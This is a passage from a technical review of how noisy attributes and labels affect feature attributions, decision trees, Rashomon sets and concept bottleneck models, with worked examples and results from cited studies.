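Simulations avoid these difficulties because the true effect of each attribute is known. In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) simulated an electric arc furnace, which melts metal with an electric current. Their models predicted the carbon content of the steel from inputs such as arc power and the rates of oxygen and carbon injection. For each of about 10,000 simulated records, they calculated exactly how a small change in each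 input would affect the carbon content. They also made a simpler dataset of 5,000 records from a quadratic function of two inputs.

They added increasing amounts of random error to the training inputs and left the target and the test records exact. They trained linear regression, boosted trees and a group of neural networks on the noisy data, and repeated the procedure 50 times with different splits. They then compared the explanations from five methods with the true effects: LIME, SHAP and three methods that use the model's derivatives, either at the record itself or averaged over similar records.

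To put the methods on a common scale, they multiplied each attribute's explanation score by the attribute's value and rescaled the results to range from 0 to 1 within each record. They did the same with the true derivatives. The final score is one minus the mean squared difference between the two sets of numbers. A perfect explanation therefore scores 1, while meaningless explanations scored about 0.55.

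The scores of the derivative-based methods fell as noise made the models less accurate, but stayed fairly constant for boosted trees as long as the trees predicted well. The explanations got worse mainly when the model had failed to learn the process, so the model was the source of the problem. A little noise improved the derivative-based explanations of the boosted trees on the furnace data. The researchers suggest that the noise had a smoothing effect, which is plausible because a tree's predictions change in sudden steps, making its derivatives erratic.

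LIME and SHAP scored poorly even without noise. Kantz and colleagues conclude that neither is suitable for measuring how an input affects the output, though they acknowledge that their score favours derivative-based methods. This bias can give a perfect SHAP explanation of a perfect model the worst possible score, 0. Suppose the process is y = x₁ + x₂, both inputs average zero, and a record has x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 1. Both true derivatives are 1, and multiplying them by the inputs gives −2 and 1, which rescale to 0 and 1. The correct SHAP values are already −2 and 1, so multiplying them by the inputs gives 4 and 1, which rescale to 1 and 0, the reverse of the result for the true derivatives.

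SHAP's low scores in this experiment are thus poor evidence that it fails on noisy data. Like the ranking measures discussed earlier, the rescaled score also cannot detect when all effects shrink equally.

### Irrelevant inputs and inverted labels

*ChaosMining* (Shi, Kan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether attributions can pick out a few informative inputs among many irrelevant ones. Irrelevant inputs differ from attribute noise but also give a model accidental patterns to learn. In the numerical part of the benchmark, networks learned formulas from 10,000 records, usually with 100 irrelevant inputs. Predictions improved with fewer irrelevant inputs, less label noise or more records, and the attributions generally ranked a larger share of the informative inputs at the top.

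For the image tests, the researchers placed a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels on a background of 224 by 224 pixels, which was either random noise or a picture of flowers. Networks had to recognise the small photograph. The researchers then drew the smallest rectangle around the pixels with the highest attributions and measured its overlap with the photograph on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives results for photographs placed in the centre.

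| Network and background | Accuracy | Overlap, plain gradients | Overlap, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, random noise | 10.0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Vision transformer, random noise | 48.1% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Vision transformer, flowers | 52.5% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| GoogLeNet, random noise | 79.0% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| GoogLeNet, flowers | 81.2% | 0.78 | 0.57 |

VGG13 never learned the task. Its accuracy is no better than guessing among the ten classes, so no explainer could have found the photograph by describing the network correctly. A rectangle around the entire picture would get an overlap of 0.02, because the photograph fills about 2% of the picture.

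GoogLeNet did learn the task, and plain gradients located the photograph much better than Integrated Gradients did. Both methods explained the same model, so the difference must come from the explainers or the score. A single stray pixel can lower the score sharply. If an explainer marked the photograph perfectly but also marked one pixel in a corner of the picture, the rectangle would grow to 128 by 128 pixels, and the overlap would fall from 1 to 0.06.

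In the sound tests, only one of ten channels contained speech, and the score was that channel's share of the total absolute attribution. For one network with 74% accuracy, the share was 0.68 for plain gradients but only 0.26 for Integrated Gradients. This score did not depend on a rectangle, so stray pixels are not the only reason for the weak results of Integrated Gradients. Shi and colleagues suggest two others. The all-zero reference input may be a poor choice, and the straight line from it to the real input may pass through unrealistic inputs. They did not test SHAP or LIME.

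*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, the benchmark of decision trees mentioned earlier, is useful because it reports both what the models learned and the explanations produced for them. Each of its 24 datasets has 1,000 records, two attributes and one of two labelling rules. Under the NOT rule, x₁ alone determines the label. Under the XOR rule, the label depends on the combination of x₁ and x₂, and the two are equally important. The researchers inverted 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels. For uncorrelated attributes, the table gives a tree's accuracy and the importance of x₁ and x₂ in its splits.

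| Labels inverted | NOT: accuracy | NOT: importance | XOR: accuracy | XOR: importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 and 0.00 | 100% | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| 25% | 72% | 1.00 and 0.00 | 70% | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.39 and 0.61 | 52% | 0.83 and 0.17 |

When 25% of the labels are inverted, the true rule would match only about 75% of them, so an accuracy of 70% or 72% means the tree had nearly learned the rule. Its importances also hardly changed. With 50% inverted, the labels were random and the model failed. The tree's importances still differed clearly, but there was no correct ranking for an explainer to find. Eight of the 24 datasets have this level of noise, so the explainers' average scores over the whole benchmark partly reflect failures of the trees.

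Even with correct labels, a random forest with 100% accuracy on the NOT data assigned 16% of the importance to the irrelevant attribute. Forests usually consider only a random selection of attributes at each split, so some trees may have had to use the irrelevant one.

Noise lowered the importance that every explainer gave to the attributes. Tree Interpreter, which adds up the changes in the prediction along a record's path through the tree, was the most sensitive. The researchers advise against using it on very noisy data, but this advice is questionable if the aim is to describe the model, because Tree Interpreter breaks down the tree's own calculation and its scores should change when noise changes the tree. By the same standard, the importance that LIME gave to irrelevant attributes is a fault, because the trees trained on correct NOT labels never used them.

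### Signal mass and uncertain predictions

The speech channel's share of the attribution is an example of what Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call signal mass. For SHAP scores φ_j, it is the share of the total absolute value that falls on real features instead of added noise features:

signal mass = Σ|φ_j| over the real features / Σ|φ_j| over all features

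They measured how signal mass depends on model uncertainty, which they estimated from how much the predictions of several versions or parts of a model disagree. For a random forest, for example, this is the variance between the individual trees' predictions. They added columns of random numbers to tabular datasets and retrained the models. Random forests received between one and ten noise features for each real one, and logistic regression between one and three. They then calculated SHAP scores for 50 test records with low uncertainty, 50 with high uncertainty and 50 chosen at random.

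Signal mass was consistently higher for the records with low uncertainty. For the records with high uncertainty, the attributions shifted substantially towards the noise features. The random records fell in between. The paper shows the sizes of these differences only in a chart.

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful, but low signal mass can be a correct description of the model. Suppose a linear model has a coefficient of 2 for one real feature and accidental coefficients of 0.2 for five noise features, and every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On average, the noise features add about 0.8 to the sum of absolute SHAP scores. If a record's real feature is 2, that feature's score is 4 and the signal mass is about 4/4.8, or 0.83. If the real feature is 0.2, its score is 0.4 and the signal mass is about 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. Both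 explanations are exact, because the noise matters more to the prediction when a record's real features are close to average. Such a record is often close to the boundary between classes, where predictions tend to be uncertain.

A second test in the paper has a similar weakness. The researchers replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with their median values and measured the change in the log-odds. The change was much larger for predictions with low uncertainty, which the researchers took as evidence that SHAP had identified the important features better for those predictions. But a confident prediction starts with larger log-odds, which can therefore fall further.

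Model uncertainty was a more convincing warning of unstable explanations. The researchers added noise to the test records of random forests and used Kendall's tau to compare the SHAP rankings before and after. Leaving out the most uncertain half of the predictions raised the average agreement from 0.821 to 0.937 for data on dry beans and from 0.879 to 0.965 for data on rice, but only from 0.740 to 0.777 for data on wine quality. The wine labels are subjective ratings, and the researchers suggest that noise in these ratings makes the model uncertain almost everywhere, so uncertainty is less useful for telling stable explanations from unstable ones.

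Systematic label errors do not necessarily make a model uncertain. If the clinic in the hypertension example retrained its model on random resamples of the 2,000 records, about 95% of the new models would estimate that risk is between 8 and 16 percentage points lower in the poorer district, an effect that does not exist.

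## Decision trees and rules learned from noisy data

Decision trees and short lists of rules need no separate explainer because people can read the model itself. Errors in the training data can still mislead them by changing the tests in the tree, their order and the predictions at its leaves.

### How a tree chooses a split

At each node of a tree, the training algorithm scores every available question by how well it separates positive from negative labels. One popular score uses the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive labels among the records at the node. The impurity is 0 if all the labels agree and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed. The gain of a question is the impurity of the node minus the average impurity of the two groups that the question creates, with each group weighted by its size. With two classes, this simplifies to

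gain = 2a(1 − a)(p_L − p_R)²

Here a is the share of records that go to the left group, and p_L and p_R are the shares of positive labels in the left and right groups. The algorithm chooses the question with the largest gain, then repeats the search within each group.

The questions use only the attributes, so uniform label flips do not change which records go left. By the earlier formula for noisy probabilities, the flips shrink the difference between p_L and p_R by the factor 1 − 2ρ. The gain of a question is proportional to the square of that difference, so the flips multiply every gain by (1 − 2ρ)² and do not change which question has the highest gain.

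Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, proved this for Gini gain and two similar scores, assuming unlimited data. They also proved that a leaf that predicts by majority vote keeps its prediction as long as ρ is below one half. But the percentage in the leaf changes. If 90% of the patients in a leaf are ill and 20% of the labels flip, the leaf will show 74% as ill.

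Entropy, another popular score, lacks this guarantee. In a counterexample from Ghosh and colleagues, 30% of the labels at a node are positive. One question divides the records into equal halves with 10% and 50% positives. A second question splits off 30% of the records, of which only 1% are positive, and the rest are 42% positive. With correct labels, the second question scores higher (a gain of 0.169 bits, compared with 0.147) because entropy gives high scores to splits that produce nearly pure groups. If 40% of the labels flip, the nearly pure group becomes 40% positive, and the first question scores higher. The researchers regard the example as unusual, because flips did not change the best split in their many simulations.

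### A small tree with a fifth of its labels flipped

Real datasets are limited, so splits on irrelevant attributes can show gains by chance that rival the gains from relevant ones. In a hypothetical clinic with 400 patients, half are over 50, and half of each age group smoke. The disease affects 10% of patients under 50 whether or not they smoke, 40% of older non-smokers and 70% of older smokers. The records also contain 20 irrelevant yes-or-no attributes, each true of half the patients. The correct tree splits on age first, then splits the older patients by smoking.

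For each node, the table gives the gain of the correct question and the gain that the best of the 20 irrelevant attributes would typically have by chance. Each cell gives the value with correct labels, then the value with 20% of the labels flipped.

| Node | Correct question | Best irrelevant attribute |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 patients | Age: 0.101 and 0.036 | 0.005 and 0.005 |
| 200 patients over 50 | Smoking: 0.045 and 0.016 | 0.011 and 0.011 |
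| 200 patients under 50 | None | 0.004 and 0.009 |

The flips leave only 36% of each real gain, but the gains that irrelevant attributes get by chance stay the same or rise. Age is still far ahead at the first node. Among the older patients, the gain from smoking was about four times that of the best irrelevant attribute and is now only one and a half times as large. By a normal approximation, an irrelevant attribute would beat smoking in about 3% of such samples with correct labels and in 36% with flipped ones. More than a third of clinics like this one would therefore get a tree that splits first on age and then, among the older patients, on an irrelevant attribute. Deeper splits are usually the first to change because they rest on fewer records and often reflect smaller differences.

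Ghosh and colleagues show that the number of records needed for a reliable choice grows with ρ in the same way as for estimating an effect, so it is nine times larger at 40% flips than at 20%. This roughly matches their experiments on simulated data arranged like a two-by-two checkerboard, where a tree reached 95% accuracy with 400 records at 20% flips and with 4,000 at 40%. Trees with very small leaves lost accuracy even with 20,000 training records, while leaves of at least 50 records were enough to cope with 30% flips.

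With at least 250 records per leaf, the tree's accuracy on correct test labels was still 99.0% when 40% of the training labels were flipped. A support vector machine, which separates the classes with a single boundary, fell to 76.4%. But two almost perfectly accurate trees can contain quite different rules. On a two-by-two checkerboard, no single split separates the classes at all, so chance determines the first split even when every label is correct.

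### Why trees grow on wrong labels

The last row of the table shows why noisy labels tend to produce larger trees. No question has real predictive value for the patients under 50, but the flips raise their share of positive labels from 10% to 26% and double the best gain a question achieves by chance. When all the labels in a group agree, no question has any gain and the algorithm stops. Flipping a few of those labels makes gains possible, and an algorithm that keeps splitting until the labels agree will create leaves to fit individual labeling errors.

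The opposite can happen if the algorithm requires a minimum gain. With a minimum of 0.02, the clinic's tree would include smoking if the labels were correct but leave it out after the flips.

In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011, first published in 1999), Brodley and Friedl measured this growth on five datasets. They asked specialists which classes people tend to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland in satellite data, and swapped labels only between those classes. At a noise level of 40%, each record in a confusable class had a 40% chance of a wrong label, which made 29% of all labels in the land-cover data wrong. Their algorithm grew a full tree and then pruned branches that seemed unreliable. They also trained trees after filtering out every record that three different models all misclassified.

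Each cell gives the average number of leaves without the filter, followed by the number with it.

| Noise level | Land cover | Credit approval | Road images | Outdoor scenes | Fire severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 188 and 121 | 76 and 48 | 178 and 94 | 45 and 41 | 576 and 177 |
| 5% | 271 and 129 | 90 and 56 | 234 and 94 | 98 and 43 | 577 and 179 |
| 10% | 322 and 145 | 100 and 58 | 281 and 99 | 138 and 52 | 582 and 174 |
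| 20% | 402 and 195 | 114 and 70 | 352 and 112 | 187 and 76 | 587 and 163 |
| 30% | 447 and 234 | 123 and 80 | 389 and 121 | 230 and 98 | 594 and 157 |
| 40% | 468 and 268 | 127 and 83 | 433 and 133 | 255 and 116 | 590 and 153 |

Even after pruning, the tree for outdoor scenes more than doubled in size at 5% noise and was over five times as large at 40%. A reader would have to work through about 200 extra leaves created only by the added errors. The extra leaves did not improve predictions either. On the land-cover data, the unfiltered tree's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 67.0%.

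The filtered trees were much smaller, partly because the filter removed mistakes and partly because trees tend to shrink when they have fewer training records of any kind. Brodley and Friedl cite an analysis of a related method that attributed about 42% of the reduction in tree size to the smaller training set.

A smaller tree can also be a worse description of the data. In the fire data, the labels ranked each day from "no fire" to "severe fire", and the filters treated most of the days with fires as errors. One version, which removed records that at least two of the three models misclassified, kept only 49 of the 972 days with fires. A tree trained on the remaining records would be easier to read but would contain little information about fires.

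Limiting the size of the tree prevents this growth, so noise can only change which splits the tree contains. *Optimal Hypersurface Decision Trees* (He, 2025) compared small trees of fixed size on 50 simulated datasets. As the share of flipped labels rose from 5% to 25%, test accuracy fell from 91.0% to 87.8% for CART, the standard algorithm that picks one split at a time, and from 89.9% to 87.1% for an algorithm that searches for the best small tree as a whole. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 95.7% for a third kind of tree, which can split on a weighted sum of attributes.

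These losses are modest, but the study also found that the third algorithm's trees matched the noisy training labels better than the true rule did. When labels are wrong, the tree that fits the data best may not be the true one, and a more thorough search for the best fit cannot solve that problem. The study did not report how often the trees contained the correct splits.

### Rules built on badly measured attributes

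Errors in the attributes can also add false rules to a model. Brillaki (2019), in *The Impact of Measurement Error on Prediction Rule Ensembles for Classification*, a master's thesis, studied models that consist of a short list of weighted rules. The algorithm first grows many trees on random parts of the data. It turns every path from the top of a tree into a yes-or-no rule, such as "over 50 and smokes", and then uses a penalised regression to give most rules a weight of zero. The prediction is the weighted sum of the rules that remain:

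F(x) = α_0 + α_1 r_1(x) + … + α_M r_M(x)

Each r_m(x) is 1 if the record meets every condition of rule m and 0 otherwise.

Brillaki simulated data from known rules, added errors to one attribute, either numerical or yes-or-no, and checked whether the algorithm recovered the rules. For both types of attribute, larger errors made the predictions worse, and the errors could also lead the algorithm to select wrong rules. She concludes that measurement error can make conclusions drawn from the list of rules unreliable.

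The blurred threshold described earlier suggests one reason for this. Measurement error turns a sudden jump in risk into a gradual rise. One rule cannot reproduce a gradual rise, so the algorithm can predict better by adding rules with other thresholds. Readers would then see several thresholds where there is only one.

### From noise to simpler models

The clinic example compared questions at one node. The same competition takes place between whole models, and noise makes it closer. The Rashomon set contains every model f in a class whose training error is close to that of the best model:

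error(f) ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

A margin θ of 0.01, for example, allows one percentage point of extra error. The Rashomon ratio is the number of models in this set divided by the number in the whole class. Semenova and colleagues argue that noisy data lead to larger Rashomon ratios, and that this helps explain why simple models often predict as well as complicated ones. Their argument has four steps.

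First, label flips make each model's errors more variable. If a model has a true error rate L, uniform flips change its measured error rate to

L_ρ = (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ

Each prediction is either right or wrong, so the variance of the loss is L_ρ(1 − L_ρ), where L_ρ is the model's error rate. A model with an error rate of 0.1 has a variance of 0.09. If 20% of the labels flip, its error rate rises to 0.26 and its variance to 0.19. The researchers prove that the variance also rises when the flip probability varies between records, as long as it increases by the same amount for every record and the model's error rate stays below one half.

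Second, higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to performance on new data. The researchers derive an upper limit on the difference between the two, whose main term is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. In this example, that term grows by 46% even if the number of good models stays the same. An upper limit does not prove that the actual difference grows, but the difference did grow when they added flips to four real datasets and kept tree depth fixed.

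Third, analysts who see a model perform worse on held-out records usually switch to a simpler one. The researchers imitated this choice with cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. As they flipped more of the labels, up to 25%, the best depth for a decision tree fell, and so did the best number of trees in a boosted model.

The fourth step is that a simpler class contains a larger share of good models, because each extra level of depth adds many more bad trees than good ones. The researchers proved this for complete trees, assuming that correct labels clearly outnumber wrong ones in every leaf of the good trees and that the data contain enough useless attributes. They also calculated this share on 19 datasets, for trees of depth 1 to 7 and linear models with one to four attributes, and found that it fell as the models became more complex.

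If a large share of the models in a class are good, an even simpler class may also contain a good one. This is a reason to look for a simple model, though one may not exist.

### Larger trees or shallower ones?

Brodley and Friedl used the same pruning setting at every noise level and found that noise made trees larger. Semenova and colleagues chose a new depth at each level and found that noise made the best depth smaller. These results are compatible because the tree that a fixed procedure produces can be larger than the one that predicts best. Wrong labels give the algorithm more to separate, so it keeps splitting, but they also shrink the real gains from splitting, so fewer of those splits are worth making.

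A tree trained on noisy data therefore tends to have many branches that describe mistakes in the data unless someone tunes it. A well-tuned tree tends to be short, but it may omit real effects, as the clinic's tree would if it stopped after splitting on age.

Tuning works even when the held-out labels contain uniform flips, because L_ρ ranks the models in the same order as clean labels would. It can fail under feature-dependent noise, because a false split will score better on held-out labels that contain the same errors as the training labels.

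### More near-best models, and more varied ones

Noise can enlarge the Rashomon set even if the analyst does not switch to a simpler model class. By the formula for L_ρ, noise multiplies the difference between any two models' error rates by 1 − 2ρ. With unlimited data, a Rashomon set with a fixed margin θ therefore includes every model whose true error is within θ/(1 − 2ρ) of the best.

In the clinic example, the correct tree has an error rate of 22.5%, and a tree that asks only about age has an error rate of 27.5%. With a margin of four percentage points, the Rashomon set excludes the age-only tree. If 20% of the labels flip, the error rates become 33.5% and 36.5%, and the age-only tree joins the set. An analyst could then choose a nearly optimal tree in which smoking does not matter.

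To measure how much the good models differ, Semenova and colleagues introduce pattern diversity. A pattern is the list of predictions that a model makes for the training records. The diversity is the average share of records on which two patterns from the Rashomon set disagree, and it equals

(2/n) Σ a_i(1 − a_i)

where a_i is the share of patterns that classify record i correctly and n is the number of records. If the patterns all agree about 80 of 100 records and divide evenly over the other 20, the diversity is 0.10.

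The researchers prove that flipping labels raises an upper limit on this measure. With a margin of 0.01, the limit is 0.22 if the best model's error rate is 0.1 and 0.41 if it is 0.26. They don't prove a lower limit, so the evidence that diversity itself rises comes from experiments. They flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and listed all the near-best trees up to a fixed depth. On average, the numbers of trees and patterns both grew. Diversity rose in most of the datasets but stayed about the same in two, probably because those were already noisy.

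The number of nearly optimal trees can be enormous. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, developed a method for listing them all, which rules out large groups of trees by proving that none of them can be good enough. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, they found about a trillion trees whose score, the error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf, was within 15% of the best. Many of these trees will differ only in minor details, and some will make the same predictions by applying the same splits in a different order. But a reader who sees only one tree cannot tell which parts of it the others share.

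### Attribute noise as a penalty on coefficients

Semenova and colleagues also studied errors in the attributes of a linear model. Suppose that every recorded attribute contains an independent error with variance s, and that the model has coefficients w_1 to w_p. The errors shift each prediction by a random amount whose variance is s times the sum of the squared coefficients. The model's average squared error on the noisy records is therefore

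squared error on exact records + s(w_1² + … + w_p²)

Ridge regression, a standard method for keeping coefficients small, adds a penalty of this form. Training on noisy attributes therefore has the same effect as choosing a simpler class of models, even if the analyst does not intend it.

This penalty is another form of the attenuation derived earlier. With one attribute of variance 1 and a true slope of β, the coefficient that minimises the sum is the attenuated slope, β/(1 + s). If only one attribute contains errors, the penalty applies only to its coefficient, which is why importance shifted from blood pressure to body weight in the earlier example.

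The researchers prove that the Rashomon ratio of ridge regression rises with this kind of noise. But the ratio can rise while the number of good models falls, so a high ratio does not by itself mean that there are many competing explanations. For example, with one attribute of variance 1, a ridge penalty of 0.1 and a fixed margin, adding errors with s = 1 narrows the range of near-best coefficients by 28% and the range of all coefficients in the class by 70%. The ratio becomes 2.4 times as large, although fewer coefficients fit well.

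### A reason to prefer simple models and to distrust any single one

Semenova and colleagues see noise as a technical reason to use readable models in medicine, lending and criminal justice. If a small tree predicts as well as a black box, choosing the tree loses no accuracy and avoids the errors that an explainer can add.

Whether noise makes the most readable splits competitive has to be checked for each dataset. It did not in He's simulations, where trees that split on weighted sums of attributes beat CART by about 6 percentage points when 5% of the labels were flipped and by about 8 points when 25% were. This is most likely because CART's splits, which test one attribute at a time, could not describe the slanted boundaries in those data.

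A single tree is also an unreliable explanation of the data because, as Xin and colleagues point out, an attribute can be important to one model without being important in general. They recommend reporting the lowest and highest importance an attribute has among all the near-best models, a range known as model class reliance. In the clinic example, the lower end for smoking would be above zero with correct labels and zero after the flips. A careful reader would then conclude that the data no longer show whether smoking matters, which is more accurate than what either tree alone would suggest.

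Disagreement among near-best trees can also help decide which records are worth paying somebody to label. The method in *REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) lists these trees and selects the record on which they disagree most, giving better-fitting trees more influence. In simulations with 25% of the labels flipped, it reached its best accuracy nearly 100 labels sooner than methods that measured disagreement among randomised trees. The advantage grew with moderate noise but disappeared when 45% of the labels were flipped, because little signal remained for any method to find.

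Simple models are easier to compare as well as to read. An analyst can list the small trees that perform well and see where they disagree, which nobody can do for every neural network that performs well.

Using a simple model or checking that many models agree does not protect against feature-dependent label noise. In the hypertension example, splitting on the patient's district yields a Gini gain of 0.0072, about 40 times the average gain an irrelevant attribute would produce by chance among 2,000 patients. Nearly every tree trained on such records would therefore contain the same false effect of district.

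## Concept bottleneck models trained on wrong concept labels

A concept bottleneck model is readable even if it contains a large neural network, because the network must first predict a list of concepts that people have named, such as "orange beak", and the final answer depends only on that list. People label these concepts in the training data, and errors in their labels carry over directly into the explanation.

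### From a photograph to a species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species with yes-or-no labels for 112 concepts. The model identifies a bird in two steps:

1. A neural network g takes the photograph and gives each concept a probability. For a Heermann's gull, it might give 0.9 to "grey body" and 0.2 to "orange beak". The second value is a mistake, because this gull has an orange beak.
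2. A second model f, usually linear, turns these probabilities ĉ into a score for every species, b + w_1ĉ_1 + … + w_112ĉ_112, and picks the species with the highest score. Each species has its own weights.

The mistake about the beak might make f pick another grey bird. A birdwatcher who notices the mistake can change the 0.2 to 1, and f then recalculates the scores and may pick the gull.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits g to predict the recorded concepts from the photographs, and f to predict the species from the recorded concepts. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to predict the species from g's predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the species error plus a multiple of the concept error.

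The explanation of a prediction consists of the concepts that g predicts and the weights that f gives them. Wrong concept labels can damage both, because they are label noise for g and, in independent training, also attribute noise for f. The earlier calculation for misclassified yes-or-no attributes gives an idea of the effect on f. In a linear model with a single concept that is present in 10% of photographs, flipping 20% of the concept's labels shrinks its weight to 28% of the correct value, and flipping 40% shrinks it to 7%.

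### Species accuracy collapses while concept accuracy looks high

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong labels harm these models in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They used CUB and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. They flipped each concept label with a fixed probability of up to 40%, and with the same probability replaced each picture's class label (its species or kind of animal) with a random wrong one. Their main experiments used independent training and a linear f. The table gives the results for CUB, including the accuracy after a simulated expert corrects every concept.

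| Labels flipped | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 53.1% |

A concept accuracy of 85.4% sounds respectable, but with 112 concepts it means about 16 mistakes per bird, compared with 4 after clean training.

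Class accuracy was less sensitive to label noise on AwA2 than on CUB. With 30% of labels flipped, accuracy on AwA2 fell from 86.5% to 77.1%, though with 40% flipped it dropped to 41.9%. One likely reason is that AwA2 has about 750 pictures per class and CUB about 60, so random errors average out better on AwA2.

Park and colleagues also used the concept alignment score, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*. It measures whether the network's internal representation of a concept separates records that have the concept from records that lack it. The method sorts test records into clusters by that representation and calculates

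h = 1 − H(C given the clusters) / H(C)

H(C) is the entropy of the true concept labels, and the numerator is the entropy that remains once a record's cluster is known. If every cluster contains only birds with orange beaks or only birds without them, h is 1. The score averages h over all concepts and over cluster counts ranging from two to the number of records.

On CUB, the score fell from 84.3% to 58.4% when 40% of the labels were flipped. The fall is more serious than it looks, because a representation with no information about a concept would score between 50% and 60%, by a rough calculation that is in neither paper. Very small clusters tend to be uniform by chance, which raises the score.

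### Concept labels matter more than class labels

Flipping only the concept labels lowered accuracy almost as much as flipping both concept and class labels, while flipping only the class labels did little harm. Park and colleagues attribute the small effect of wrong class labels to the linear f, which predicts the class from the concepts and is too simple to memorise individual mistakes.

The comparison is also uneven, because the same flip rate removes much more information from a yes-or-no concept label than from a species label with 200 possible values. When 40% of species labels are wrong, 60% of a species' photographs still have the right name, and each wrong name appears on only about 0.2% of them. When 40% of a concept's labels are wrong, the right answer outnumbers the wrong one by only 60 to 40.

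If developers already know the rule that links the concepts to the class, they can write f themselves instead of training it, so wrong class labels cannot distort it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested such a model on boards of handwritten digits, where the rule determines whether a board is valid. When up to 30% of the class labels in the training data were flipped, the model with the written rule outperformed both a concept bottleneck model that learned f and an ordinary network.

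### The most useful concepts suffer most

Park and colleagues flipped the labels of all concepts at the same rate, but accuracy fell much more for some concepts than for others. They call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts were susceptible. With 40% of labels flipped, the network predicted susceptible concepts correctly only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the others. Nearly all of the 16 mistakes per bird were therefore about susceptible concepts.

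The susceptible concepts were also the ones that mattered most for identifying the species. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights after clean training were all susceptible. Five concepts chosen at random would all be susceptible about once in 2,000 tries.

The researchers suggest that concepts susceptible to label noise are more ambiguous, and that flipped labels obscure rare concepts. If 40% of labels flip, a concept present in 5% of photographs is recorded in 41% of them, and only 7% of those records are right. A concept present in 30% of photographs is recorded in 46%, so the two look almost equally common.

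Neither suggestion fully explains an accuracy below 50%, which is worse than chance. Noise may push the network towards predicting what is true of most birds, though the paper does not test this. Those predictions would be wrong for the concepts that distinguish a species from most other birds.

The weights in f change too. For Le Conte's sparrow, the five most influential concepts kept roughly the same order at 20% flips. At 40%, "grey back" and "yellow upper tail" had almost no weight, "orange upper tail" had a negative weight, and irrelevant concepts had some of the largest weights. Brewer's blackbird showed the same pattern. The shrinkage calculated above would produce this pattern, because the real weights become very small while the chance variation from a few dozen photographs per species does not. Someone who used these weights to learn how to recognise a Le Conte's sparrow would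 look for the wrong features.

### Why correcting concepts by hand cannot repair the weights

Changing a concept from 0 to 1 adds that concept's weight to a species' score. If noise has shrunk the weight of "grey back" from 2 to 0.1, a correct intervention that should add 2 to the sparrow's score adds only 0.1. If the weight has the wrong sign, the correction moves the prediction away from the right species.

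Once an expert has corrected every concept, the photograph and g no longer affect the prediction, so the last column of the table measures f alone. After training with 40% flips, f identifies only 53.1% of birds from fully correct concepts, compared with 74.3% for the cleanly trained model without any corrections.

Each correction also applies to only one picture. The flaws in g remain and can cause similar errors on the next picture, as *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out. That paper instead corrects the training labels and estimates the model that retraining on them would produce.

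Experts also make mistakes. When Park and colleagues deliberately entered a few wrong corrections, models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) let the simulated expert enter a probability instead of a definite yes or no. Even slight uncertainty made corrections much less useful to models trained only on definite labels. Training on probabilities helped, but too much uncertainty in the training labels was harmful.

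### Joint training keeps the accuracy and loses the concepts

The collapse to 4.0% depends on the training method. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a weakness of independent training: f learns from recorded concepts but in use receives g's predictions, which have different errors. Sequential training avoided this mismatch and, with 30% of labels flipped, reached a species accuracy of 47.0% on CUB, compared with 23.3% for independent training. But with 40% flipped, it reached only 6.1%.

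Jointly trained models still identified 50.1% of the birds with 40% of labels flipped, but their concept accuracy was only 57.3%. On AwA2, their class accuracy fell from 88.8% to 81.7%, while their concept accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.4%. Joint training can lower the species error by changing what g's outputs represent, so the output named "orange beak" may represent some other clue about the species.

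False explanations may do more harm when a model still identifies most animals correctly than when its accuracy collapses. People will soon stop using a model that misidentifies 96% of birds, but they could rely on the more accurate model's false explanations for years.

### Sharpness-aware training and choosing what to correct

Park and colleagues tested two remedies, one applied during training and one applied when the model is used. The training remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation, favours parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At each step, the algorithm moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. Each cell in the table gives the class accuracy with ordinary training, then with sharpness-aware training.

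| Labels flipped | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.31% and 78.96% | 86.45% and 87.75% |
| 20% | 50.35% and 54.21% | 82.34% and 85.73% |
| 40% | 3.99% and 4.95% | 41.85% and 46.53% |

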